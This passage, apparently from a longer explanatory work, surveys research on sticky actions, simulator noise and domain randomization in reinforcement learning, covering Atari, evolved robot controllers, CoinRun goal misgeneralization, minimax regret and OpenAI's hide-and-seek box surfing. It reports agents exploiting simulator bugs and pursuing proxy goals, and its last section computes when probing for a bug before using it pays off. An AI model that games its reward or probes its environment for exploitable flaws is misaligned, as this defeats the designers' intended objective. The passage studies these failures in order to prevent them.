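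In the simplest type of maze, agents reached the full score of 2.1 on their training mazes, however many they trained on. On new mazes, the best agents averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. The training score alone was therefore not enough to tell whether an agent had learned to solve mazes in general or only the ten it trained on.

The researchers then measured how much the agents could memorize by making each object's reward positive or negative at random and keeping the signs fixed for each maze. An agent could do well only by remembering which objects were good in which maze. The best agents still averaged 2.0 when training on 1,000 such mazes, but −0.1 on new ones.

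Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this memorization by adding random starts, sticky actions at 0.25, or both during training. This raised scores on new mazes a little, but in the simplest mazes the agents still learned the random rewards almost perfectly. In larger mazes with scattered obstacles, using both made a large set of random mazes harder to memorize, but the agents still overfit seriously.

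Zhang and colleagues also tried using noise to detect memorization. They trained agents without noise, then tested them with it on the same mazes. Agents that did badly on new mazes still scored well in this test, at every level of stickiness tested. For example, when a sticky action carried one agent up instead of right, it stepped back down, tried again, and still collected every available point. The agent had trained on ten mazes, and in an unfamiliar one it stayed in a corner until time ran out. The researchers call what it had learned a "soft" lookup table, because small errors did not disrupt it.

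That agent failed when it started from a distant point in a familiar maze, so random starts can sometimes reveal memorization that sticky actions miss. But random starts did not reliably expose agents that had memorized large numbers of random mazes, because these agents had also learned how to move around. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing agents on levels kept separate from training, even when the environment is noisy.

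Sticky actions are easy to handle in the mazes because a wrong step loses only a little time, or 0.01 points if the agent bumps into a wall, and the agent can usually undo it. The same soft lookup table might fail in a game where one late move is fatal. But the experiment does show that an agent can react to what it sees and correct its errors while still depending on the particular levels it trained on.

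### Whether training needs noise too

Sticky actions can also change which learning method looks best. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) introduced a software package that turned them on by default. It included four agents, DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN, whose developers had all published results without sticky actions. In Space Invaders, the agents' relative performance was similar under the original and new settings. In Seaquest, C51 was far ahead under the original settings, but IQN led under the new ones.

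This comparison can't establish whether C51 relied on Seaquest's determinism, because Castro and colleagues also changed the amount of random exploration and ended training episodes when the game was over instead of when the agent lost a life. They attribute the overall change in scores mostly to sticky actions, but they do not isolate the cause of the new ranking.

A sharper disagreement arose in 2018, when Uber announced Go-Explore, an algorithm for games with very rare rewards. Without game-specific knowledge, it scored over 35,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, more than three times the previous best. In the benchmark by Machado and colleagues, which used sticky actions, DQN had scored 0 in that game and Blob-PROST had scored 574, after 200 million frames each.

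Go-Explore works in two phases, according to a summary by the research laboratory Vitalab (2018). In the first phase, the algorithm keeps an archive of situations it has reached and the best route to each. It picks a situation, restores the emulator to a saved copy of that moment, and explores from there, adding any new situations or better routes to the archive. This phase is deterministic. In the second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the best routes so that it can play when conditions vary.

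The dispute was over whether this result could be compared with those of agents that had faced noise throughout training. Machado and colleagues had proposed sticky actions for both training and evaluation. Restoring saved states also gives an algorithm an advantage that ordinary players don't have. The argument for allowing the comparison was that if the aim is a policy that copes with noise, a noisy test measures that directly, and developers may train the policy using whatever their simulator allows. Go-Explore's developers replied that their networks already beat earlier results in tests with sticky actions, even without preparation for that kind of noise. Uber also added a section on randomness to its announcement.

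The developers later applied a strict standard themselves, objecting that a rival method had earned its Atari results under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

When an algorithm can save its progress, noise during training is a weak barrier to finding a brittle exploit, because a failed attempt loses little progress. The exploit with 20 exactly timed changes takes about 315 full attempts on average under sticky actions, but it would take only about 27 tries in total if the agent could save after each successful change and retry only the next one. Noise in the final test is a stronger barrier because the policy has to perform the whole sequence without saves. An exploit with looser timing could still pass through both phases of such a method and survive the test.

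### Today's defaults

Sticky actions became the recommended setting, but not every study uses them. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used them with a probability of 0.25 in all its experiments, for the reasons Machado and colleagues had given. The ALE has turned them on by default since version 0.5.0, and its maintainers strongly encourage researchers to keep that setting.

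The maintainers nevertheless offer every game in two versions, according to *Environments*, another part of the Farama Foundation's documentation. They describe v5, which uses sticky actions with a probability of 0.25, as following best practices, and call NoFrameskip-v4, which has no sticky actions, the most popular. They also warn that sticky actions can lower scores, so researchers should check the setting before comparing results.

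Tools that run many games in parallel tend to leave sticky actions off by default. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* lists a default probability of zero, with up to 30 idle steps at the start of each episode. EnvPool, another such tool, also defaults to zero so that results are deterministic. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* lists the same default for its Atari games.

| Software | Default repeat probability | Default frame skip |
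|---|---|---|
| ALE, v5 games | 0.25 | 4 |
| ALE, NoFrameskip-v4 games | 0 | 1 |
| ALE vector environment | 0 | 4 |
| OpenEnv Atari games | 0 | 4 |
| Gymnasium's StickyAction component | none; the user must choose | the underlying game's |

A researcher can therefore train an agent on a nearly deterministic game without choosing to. Papers from 2025 and 2026 use software with both kinds of default, so an Atari score is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the repeat probability. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark built on the ALE, offers more control than this single setting. It modifies Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and BankHeist so that researchers can adjust several types of randomness separately.

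### Robust scores and intended play

The Atari experiments measure how much of its score an agent keeps under noise. They don't show how the agent earned its points, so the collapse of the Brute's score is evidence of memorization but not of an exploit.

A high score under noise does not rule out an exploit either. Machado and colleagues note that agents in some games can maximize their score by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what human players would consider the main goal. An agent in such a loop can still watch the screen and correct for a late button press. If it kept 95% of its points under sticky actions, it would look as robust as an agent that was pursuing the main goal.

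A fall in score is just as ambiguous. An agent may score less under sticky actions because a brittle exploit no longer works, or because legitimate play has become harder, as seems to have happened with Blob-PROST in Asterix. To tell which happened, researchers need either a second measurement that the agent is not trying to maximize, such as the number of levels it completes, or a person to watch the recordings.

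## Noise within a trial and variation between trials

Sticky actions follow the same rule in every episode. An agent cannot predict which of its new button presses will fail, but about a quarter of them will. Its policy may come to depend on that rate, as it can on anything else that stays the same throughout training.

Robotics researchers usually call an episode a trial. Within-trial noise disturbs the agent during a trial. With between-trial variation, a condition stays constant throughout a trial and is redrawn for the next. In the invented game with the faulty wall, a floor that becomes slippery at random moments would be within-trial noise, and a floor whose grip changes only between trials would be between-trial variation.

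If a trick scores E when some condition holds and F otherwise, and the condition holds in a fraction f of trials, the trick's average score is fE + (1 − f)F. If the trick depends on a noise level that is the same in every trial, f is 1 however strong the noise is. Redrawing the noise level between trials lowers f.

### Three noise levels and one small robot

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much noise a simulator should contain. They used the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors that can detect nearby objects or measure ambient light. They evolved small neural networks to control it. A program scored a population of 64 networks on a task, bred new ones mostly from the better scorers, and made small random changes to the offspring. Like reinforcement learning, this process favors whatever scores well.

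In one task, the robot had to move around a square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. The score was V(1 − √D), where V measured wheel speed and D measured how much the robot turned to one side over the whole trial. The score had no collision penalty, because a robot that keeps hitting things cannot travel fast and straight. In the other task, the robot had to find a desk lamp, starting from the far end of a larger arena.

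The researchers evolved networks for each task in a simulator with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the real robot, and with double that noise. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, thirty runs in all, and transferred the resulting networks to a real Khepera. They then rated each network out of ten for its behavior in simulation and, separately, for how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation.

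| Task | Average mark | No noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Behavior in simulation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Match with reality | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | Behavior in simulation | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Light seeking | Match with reality | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Observed noise did best on every measure, though the marks are subjective and each average covers only five networks. One bad failure accounts for much of the low match for light seeking with double noise. Without it, the average would be 6.25, still well below 7.8.

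As one would expect, networks from the noiseless simulator usually behaved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation, while most of those from the double-noise simulator behaved less erratically or responded less.

One of the noiseless networks avoided obstacles by always turning exactly ninety degrees. Without noise, the simulated robot always reacted identically to the same situation, so it could circle the room forever and score well, even though the network ignored its sensors on one side. The real Khepera never turned through quite the same angle twice, so it could not settle into the circuit, and it hit objects on its blind side. A little noise in the simulator would probably have ruined this exploit.

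The serious failure in light seeking came from a network that needed more noise than the real robot had. It used two light sensors, each controlling the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, and the network treated such weak readings as no signal. In the double-noise simulator, random error occasionally pushed both readings high enough at once to move the robot forward. With less noise, the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

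The second network found the lamp almost as well as possible in simulation, so it had not cheated, but its behavior failed to transfer. It relied on the noise just as the other network relied on exact turns, because in both cases the simulator supplied the same conditions in every trial.

Noise also affected which strategies evolved. Without it, evolution tended to produce hit-or-miss strategies that scored extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others. The program scored each network on only two trials, so a lucky pair of starting positions could carry such a strategy into the next generation. Noise made these strategies more likely to score badly than well. Doubling the noise, however, made the scores so variable that luck mattered again.

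### Making the simulator's inventions useless

Two years later, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) turned these lessons into a method for building simulators. It distinguishes two parts of a simulator. Base-set aspects model something real that the behavior needs, such as how the robot moves when its wheels turn. Implementation aspects have no basis in reality, but the programmer has to fill them in somehow for the simulation to run.

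Base-set and implementation aspects can be hard to separate. Suppose a real sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points at a black wall. That range is a base-set aspect. But the programmer must also decide which value the simulated sensor returns at each moment, which might always be 7 or might vary randomly across the range. Unless the real sensor behaves the same way, that choice is an implementation aspect, and a controller that relies on it may fail on the real robot.

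Jakobi's method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of real interactions between the robot and its surroundings that is sufficient for the task, and model them.
2. Vary every implementation aspect from trial to trial, so much that no controller can score reliably by using it.
3. Vary every base-set aspect slightly from trial to trial, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model.

If the method works, the surviving controllers ignore the parts of the simulation that the programmer made up and tolerate small errors in the rest. Jakobi argued that the simulator could then be crude. The main limit is that too much variation would prevent any reliable controller from evolving.

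Jakobi chose between-trial variation because of the light seeker that depended on double noise. It had faced the same excessive noise in every trial, so it had adapted to one unrealistic world instead of learning to cope with many. He wrote that adding a lot of noise to every implementation aspect would be tempting but inadequate, since controllers can use noise that is always there. A simulator should still include realistic noise during each trial, but the amount should change between trials along with everything else.

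The method fails if all the variants of an implementation aspect share a feature that agents can exploit. In the invented game, the designers might vary the wall's color, position and thickness but leave the faulty collision code unchanged. An agent that passed through the wall by jumping on contact could then do so in every version. Jakobi acknowledged that it might be very difficult to ensure that the variants had nothing in common. But he expected that, with enough variation, it would be much easier to evolve agents that ignored an unreliable feature than agents that relied on what its variants shared.

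A controller with memory could also get around the variation. Conditions stay fixed during a trial, so it could test them at the start and use a trick only when it would work. If the faulty wall were thin enough to pass through in only some trials, an agent might bump into it once and take the detour if it couldn't get through.

Jakobi wanted controllers that did well in every trial, but his program ranked them by their average score. This can favor an exploit that rarely works but scores very high when it does. Jakobi's own tasks offered no such payoff, but with the payoffs used earlier for the invented game, an exploit that works in only 3% of trials still has a higher average than honest play.

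### A maze and a triangle

Jakobi tested the method on two robots. In the first experiment, a Khepera drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side and came to a T-junction, where it had to remember which side the light had been on and turn that way.

The simulator had only about 300 lines of code and contained no T-junction. When the simulated robot had traveled far enough down the first corridor, the program lifted it out, turned it ninety degrees and put it in the middle of a second one. The robot then faced a wall with open space on both sides, as it would at a real junction, but it also had a solid wall behind it where the real maze had an opening. Jakobi treated this part of the wall as an implementation aspect. The sensors facing it returned high values in some trials and low or random ones in others, so a controller could not use them to decide where to turn.

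Jakobi also varied the width and length of the corridor, the length of the lit section and the robot's starting angle. To account for errors in the movement model, he added a small offset to the wheel speeds in each trial, which made the robot curve when it should have gone straight. Evolution took about four hours on a computer of the time, and he calculated that the same trials would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot.

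He then ran one of the evolved networks on a real Khepera 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 centimeters wide. It turned the correct way every time. The network had evolved in simulated corridors between 13 and 23 centimeters wide, so the narrowest real corridor was outside that range.

In the second experiment, a camera-carrying robot suspended from a frame had to approach a white triangle and not a white square. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved directly on the robot were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely under a set of lamps that flashed at different rates. Jakobi used the flashing lamps for his test.

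Jakobi's simulator used two brightness ranges instead of a model of the lamps, since black walls almost always appeared between 0 and 13 on a 15-point scale and the white shapes between 14 and 15. How brightness changed within those ranges was an implementation aspect, which he varied between trials. Brightness changed at random over time in some trials, changed when the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in the rest. A controller that relied on either steady light or constant flicker would therefore fail in some trials. The floor and ceiling could have any brightness, so controllers could not rely on them as cues.

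The real robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when it was on the right and 97 of 100 when it was on the left. One of the five failures happened while someone was polishing the robot's rails and Jakobi was blocking the lights. In three others, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time, although in two of these it was already heading for the triangle.

These are strong results for such crude simulators, but each success count comes from a single evolved network. Jakobi also did not evolve controllers in the same simulators with only within-trial noise, so the experiments do not isolate the benefit of varying conditions between trials. The variation also made reliable controllers harder to evolve. He first tried the earlier researchers' type of neural network on the triangle task, but run after run produced no reliable controller, and he had to design a different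 type of network.

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux proposed a different method in *The Transferability Approach* (2013). They suspected that the controllers scoring highest in simulation often exploited badly modeled physics. Their method tests a few controllers on the real robot, measures how much each one's behavior differs from the simulation, and uses the results to predict the discrepancy for other controllers. Evolution then favors both a high score and a small predicted discrepancy. They tested the method on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, comparing it with several alternatives, including a noise-based method inspired by Jakobi's. It needed about ten experiments on the physical robot to find efficient controllers that transferred well.

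Real trials can expose a mismatch between simulation and reality that nobody thought to randomize, which is the kind Jakobi's method handles worst. But they require a physical robot, and they detect only such mismatches, so an exploit that works equally well in simulation and reality would go undetected.

### Regularities that nobody meant to include

Jakobi's method depends on the designer finding every feature that needs to vary. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the designers missed one. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were evolving neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edibility of each object every generation so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

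Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The program always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last been right. Changing which objects were edible did not affect this exploit, because it never used the objects' identity.

The researchers fixed the problem by shuffling the order of the items. If each item is equally likely to be food or poison, whatever came before it, the alternating rule is right only half the time. Shuffling worked because it varied the feature the exploit depended on. Elsewhere in the collection, digital organisms evade a test by recognizing its unchanging inputs.

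### How often the coin has to move

The same kind of mistake can go unnoticed when the agent does exactly what its designers want during training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the far left of a level and has to reach a coin. A program generates as many levels as the researchers need, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The obstacles and enemies differ between levels, but the coin is always on the far right.

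Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. As in the exploit with the food, the agents relied on something that never varied. This is not an exploit in the sense used so far, however, because the agents did collect the coin during training.

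Agents sometimes hit the misplaced coin by accident, which makes the raw success rate misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could have come from the trained agent being better at staying alive. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the original experiment with a different learning algorithm, found that an agent trained with the coin at the end scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

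A little variation in the coin's position made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when only 2% of training levels had it in a random place, and more variation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. That range is narrow, but the coin must have been away from the very end in most of those training levels. The first experiment therefore varied the share of levels with a displaced coin, while the second varied how far the coin could move.

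Small amounts of variation were less effective in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in the upper right corner, then at random positions in a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Another maze shows why it matters which feature varies. The target was a yellow line, placed at random from the start of training. In the test, the agent was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Random placement had kept it from relying on position, but the target's color and shape had always appeared together, so training gave it no reason to prefer one to the other.

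There is still no general rule for how much variation is enough. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict an agent's behavior in unfamiliar environments from its training. The study compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 new environments, and notes that little is known about the effect of training agents on several goals in sequence.

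### Finding the rare levels that matter

If the revealing cases are rare, an agent can ignore them and still score close to the maximum. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this can happen. It considers a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. In most training levels, pursuing the proxy is also the best way to achieve the true goal. The two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels, called revealing levels here.

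Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of levels are revealing. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each revealing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training only gets within some distance ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, training may end with a policy that pursues the proxy. For example, if 1% of levels are revealing and training gets within 0.02 of the best average, an agent that always runs to the corner could still have that final score.

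Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for the lowest worst-case regret instead of the highest average. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level and V is the expected return under the true goal. An adversary chooses the levels on which the policy has the most regret, and the policy learns to reduce that regret. If the agent always runs to the corner, it has no regret in levels with the cheese in the corner, so the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere.

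The researchers prove that this objective prevents goal misgeneralization in an idealized setting. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, including the revealing levels, however rare they are.

To test this in practice, the researchers trained agents in three kinds of maze, with shares of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and tested them on revealing levels. In the first maze, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and training levels usually had many more chests than keys. Domain randomization, which here meant drawing training levels at random from a fixed mixture, needed the following shares:

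| Maze | Revealing levels needed with domain randomization |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | about 10% |

The figure of 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a safe guide to other environments.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer revealing levels. One of them keeps a store of levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and trains on those. Another, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to create similar ones. With the cheese usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods trained agents to go to the cheese when 1% of levels were revealing, and some did so with fewer.

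Their weakness is that they have to estimate regret, because a training program normally does not know the best possible return. One estimate subtracts the agent's recent average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. If the agent has never done well in a level, its regret looks small, and the program may discard a level that it should keep. This happened with the keys and chests, where ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. With the exact best return for each level, ACCEL still performed well in all three mazes, even at the smallest positive share tested.

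The adversary also has to be able to reach the revealing levels. When the training mixture contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. A designer who never thought of moving the coin might also leave that change out of the editing program.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the revealing levels. That assumption fails when an exploit yields more reward than the intended behavior. Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the highest available score, so an agent that played as intended in a level where a glitch worked would have high regret. The adversary would presumably keep selecting those levels and so train the agent to use the glitch.

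## Domain randomization in robot learning

Jakobi varied his simulators from trial to trial so that controllers could not rely on details he had made up. Around 2017, researchers began using the same idea, now called domain randomization, to train much larger neural networks. They mainly wanted to move policies from simulation to real robots, but exploits were part of the problem. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning are "prone to exploiting idiosyncrasies of the simulator" and so learn behavior that is impossible in the real world.

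### How it works

Domain randomization has four steps:

1. Choose which properties of the simulator to vary, and a range for each.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every property, which creates a new world.
3. Train the policy to earn the highest average return across these worlds.
4. Run the finished policy on the real robot, usually without further training.

Let J(π; ξ) be the expected return of policy π in a world with properties ξ, and let ρ be the distribution from which the program draws ξ. The third step looks for the policy

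π\* = argmax over π of E[J(π; ξ)], with ξ drawn from ρ

This formula does not include the real robot, so the method works only if a policy that does well across the simulated worlds also does well in the real one.

Peng and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including these:

| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
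| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
| Height of the table | 0.73 to 0.77 m |

The program drew masses on a logarithmic scale, so an arm segment was equally likely to be lighter or heavier than normal. It drew most values once per episode, but changed the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step.

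Visual randomization varies a simulation's colors, textures, lighting and camera positions, while physical randomization varies its masses, friction and delays. Each removes different shortcuts. For example, a policy that finds a block by its exact shade of red fails when the colors vary, but a policy that exploits a flaw in the collision code is unaffected.

### Random colors and textures

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested visual randomization on an object detector, a neural network that estimates an object's position from a camera image. Separate, standard motion-planning software used the detector's estimates to move a robot arm.

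The researchers trained the detectors on hundreds of thousands of crude computer-generated images. Every surface had a random color or pattern, and the lights, the camera and up to ten irrelevant objects changed from image to image. They reasoned that with enough variety in the training images, the real world might look like one more variation.

On real photographs, the estimates were off by about 1.5 centimeters on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimeters on simulated images. This was accurate enough for the robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, including some on very cluttered tables.

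Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time. Without irrelevant objects in the training images, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters. Fixing the camera's position raised the error for an object on its own from 1.3 to 2.0 centimeters. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. Accuracy also fell considerably when the training images used fewer than 1,000 textures. Random textures forced the detector to rely on an object's shape and size, because color was no longer a useful clue.

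### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues ran similar comparisons on their real robot arm, this time with a learned policy controlling it. All the policies in this table had memory, so they could use information from earlier in the episode.

| Training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 89% | 28 |
| Same arm masses every time | 64% | 22 |
| Same puck friction every time | 48% | 27 |
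| Same time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| No observation noise | 25% | 12 |

The samples are too small to rank neighboring rows with confidence, but the gap between the top row and the bottom two is large. The bottom two lacked the disturbances that changed at every step, so varying conditions only between trials would not have been enough here.

The researchers also trained policies without memory. On the real arm, the one trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and the one trained without randomization failed in all ten of its trials. In another test, they attached a bag of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid. The policy with memory that was trained with full randomization still succeeded 91% of the time.

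### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI extended the method to a five-fingered robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the hand until it matched a target orientation. After each match, a new target appeared, and the attempt continued until the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets.

The researchers first measured the real hand and adjusted the simulator to match. They then varied friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times its normal value and masses between 0.5 and 1.5 times theirs. These ranges were narrower than those for the puck, but the hand had many more effects that the simulator left out. OpenAI therefore wrote custom disturbances to imitate them. In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) list five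 that the company used in later work:

- **Backlash** imitates slack in the tendons that move the fingers, which weakens a command when a motor changes direction.
- **Action latency** makes commands arrive late. In the 2018 version, each motor had a 50% chance of running about 80 milliseconds late for a whole episode.
- **Action noise** adds random errors to the commands. In 2018, the largest of these had a standard deviation equal to 5% of a command's range.
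- **Wind** imitates air moving around the cube. The 2018 simulator applied small random forces to the object to stand in for missing physics.
- **A freezing cube** sometimes cannot move, as if it were stuck on part of the hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues had seen the edge of an object catch in a screw hole that their simulator did not include.

In the 2018 experiments, policies were also tested on the real hand after training without some of the randomization. Each policy had ten attempts. The custom effects in this table include backlash, delays, action noise, random forces and brief losses of the fingertip-tracking markers.

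| Training | Median targets reached | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 13 | 18.8 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No random physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No custom effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 |

Observation noise mattered less here because the tracking system was very accurate. When the policy relied on cameras instead, leaving out the noise reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

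Randomization made training much slower. Without it, the policy learned to turn the block in about three years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours. With full randomization, it needed about 100 years of simulated experience, which took 50 hours. Randomization also did not close the reality gap, since the fully randomized policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation and 13 on the real hand.

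A year later, the same hand solved a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the neural network had to carry them out without dropping the cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) replaced hand-picked ranges with automatic domain randomization. Training begins in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand, and the program widens the ranges as the policy improves.

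Zhang and colleagues compared policies for the earlier block task on the real hand. Policies trained with fixed physical parameters averaged 2.5 successful rotations, those trained with hand-picked ranges 5.6, and those trained with automatic randomization 25.0. The first two groups both trained with all five custom disturbances, so the difference between them came from varying the other parameters.

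But wider ranges did not always help. In one automatic training run, the ranges grew between two saved versions of the policy, while its average on the real hand fell from 3.15 rotations to 2.55. That drop could be chance, but the expected improvement did not appear. To decide when to stop, Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to predict the simulated hand's next movement, then measured its errors on recordings from the real hand. These errors tracked real performance better than the width of the ranges did.

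Akkaya and colleagues found that bending a finger moved its joints differently in simulation than on the real hand. They added simulated tendons and pulleys to correct this, which improved performance significantly. Randomization therefore did not remove the need for an accurate simulator.

### Transfer as evidence about exploits

A policy that depends on a simulator bug should fail on a real robot, where the bug does not exist, so success on the real robot is evidence that the policy does not depend on one. The evidence is indirect because these experiments counted successful pushes and rotations, not exploits.

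Failure is even harder to interpret. The policy trained without randomization may have failed on the real hand because it had learned to exploit a bug, or because it had learned a sensible grip for the wrong amount of friction. For the arm, leaving out random delays probably did harm simply because the policy never learned to cope with them.

The condition of the robot also affects performance. Zhang and colleagues ran the same Rubik's cube policy eight times, using three robot hands and two sets of sensors in varying states of wear. Its average ranged from 4.3 to 20.3 successful rotations.

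A more direct test is to watch agents inside a randomized simulator and see whether they still exploit it.

### Hide-and-seek with random rooms

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which researchers trained hiders to stay out of sight and seekers to find them. Each team had one to three players, and the hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Between episodes, the program changed the layout of the game, including the number of players, the number and shape of the boxes, the starting positions, and the walls and rooms. The researchers' list of randomized features does not include friction, mass or the rules of movement.

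The agents went through six stages. They began by running and chasing, and then the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, so the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the playing area and locked them in place. The researchers expected this to be the last stage.

After about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes. A seeker dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because agents could push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and a seeker holding on to the box beneath it moved the box too.

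Box surfing was robust to this kind of randomization. The flaw it exploited was the same in every episode, so no arrangement of walls and boxes could make it unreliable. The seekers could also watch where they were going and correct their course.

The researchers let agents keep grabbing boxes while standing on them, and the hiders eventually defended themselves by locking all the boxes before building their shelter. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, this happened by about 458 million games. The defense was incomplete because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Preventing agents from grabbing a box they were standing on would have been a more direct fix.

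Agents also exploited the simulator's collision handling. Hiders pushed ramps out through the walls, which the online magazine Inverse described as a way to remove the ramps from the game. According to the technology site Packt Hub, seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Random room layouts only changed where agents could perform these tricks, but random changes to the collision physics might have made the tricks less reliable, because they need more precision than box surfing.

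Agents lost 10 points for running away from the game, which meant going outside a square 18 meters across. OpenAI wrote in its post about the project that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

Randomization may even have helped the agents discover box surfing. Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less variation. With random walls and starting positions, the agents reached all six stages, even with one player per team and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, they reached four stages when everything else varied and only two when nothing varied. Removing the walls also changed the game, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness. But variation can help agents learn general skills, such as moving boxes and climbing ramps, which the seekers needed for box surfing.

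### Testing for a bug before using it

Varying the physics could remove a bug from most of the simulated worlds, but an agent with memory could still test whether its current world has the bug, as it could with Jakobi's between-trial variation. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a bug worth 1,000 points exists in 10% of the worlds, and honest behavior earns 100 points in all of them. A blind policy, which cannot tell the worlds apart, has to make the same choice every time. If it always tries the bug and earns nothing when that fails, it averages 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points, no more than honest behavior earns without the risk.

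A policy with memory can try the bug once at the start of each episode. If the bug works, the policy uses it, and if not, the policy behaves honestly for the rest of the episode. Before the cost of the test, its average is:

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 190

Testing is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 90 points per episode. More generally, if the exploit earns E, honest behavior earns H and the bug exists in a share f of the worlds, testing beats honest behavior when it lowers the score by less than f(E − H). It beats always trying the exploit without testing when it lowers the score by less than (1 − f)H. Testing is the best choice only when both conditions hold.

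| Worlds with the bug | Always gamble | Test first, before costs | Highest worthwhile cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 550 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 190 | 90 |
| 1% | 10 | 109 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100.9 | 0.9 |

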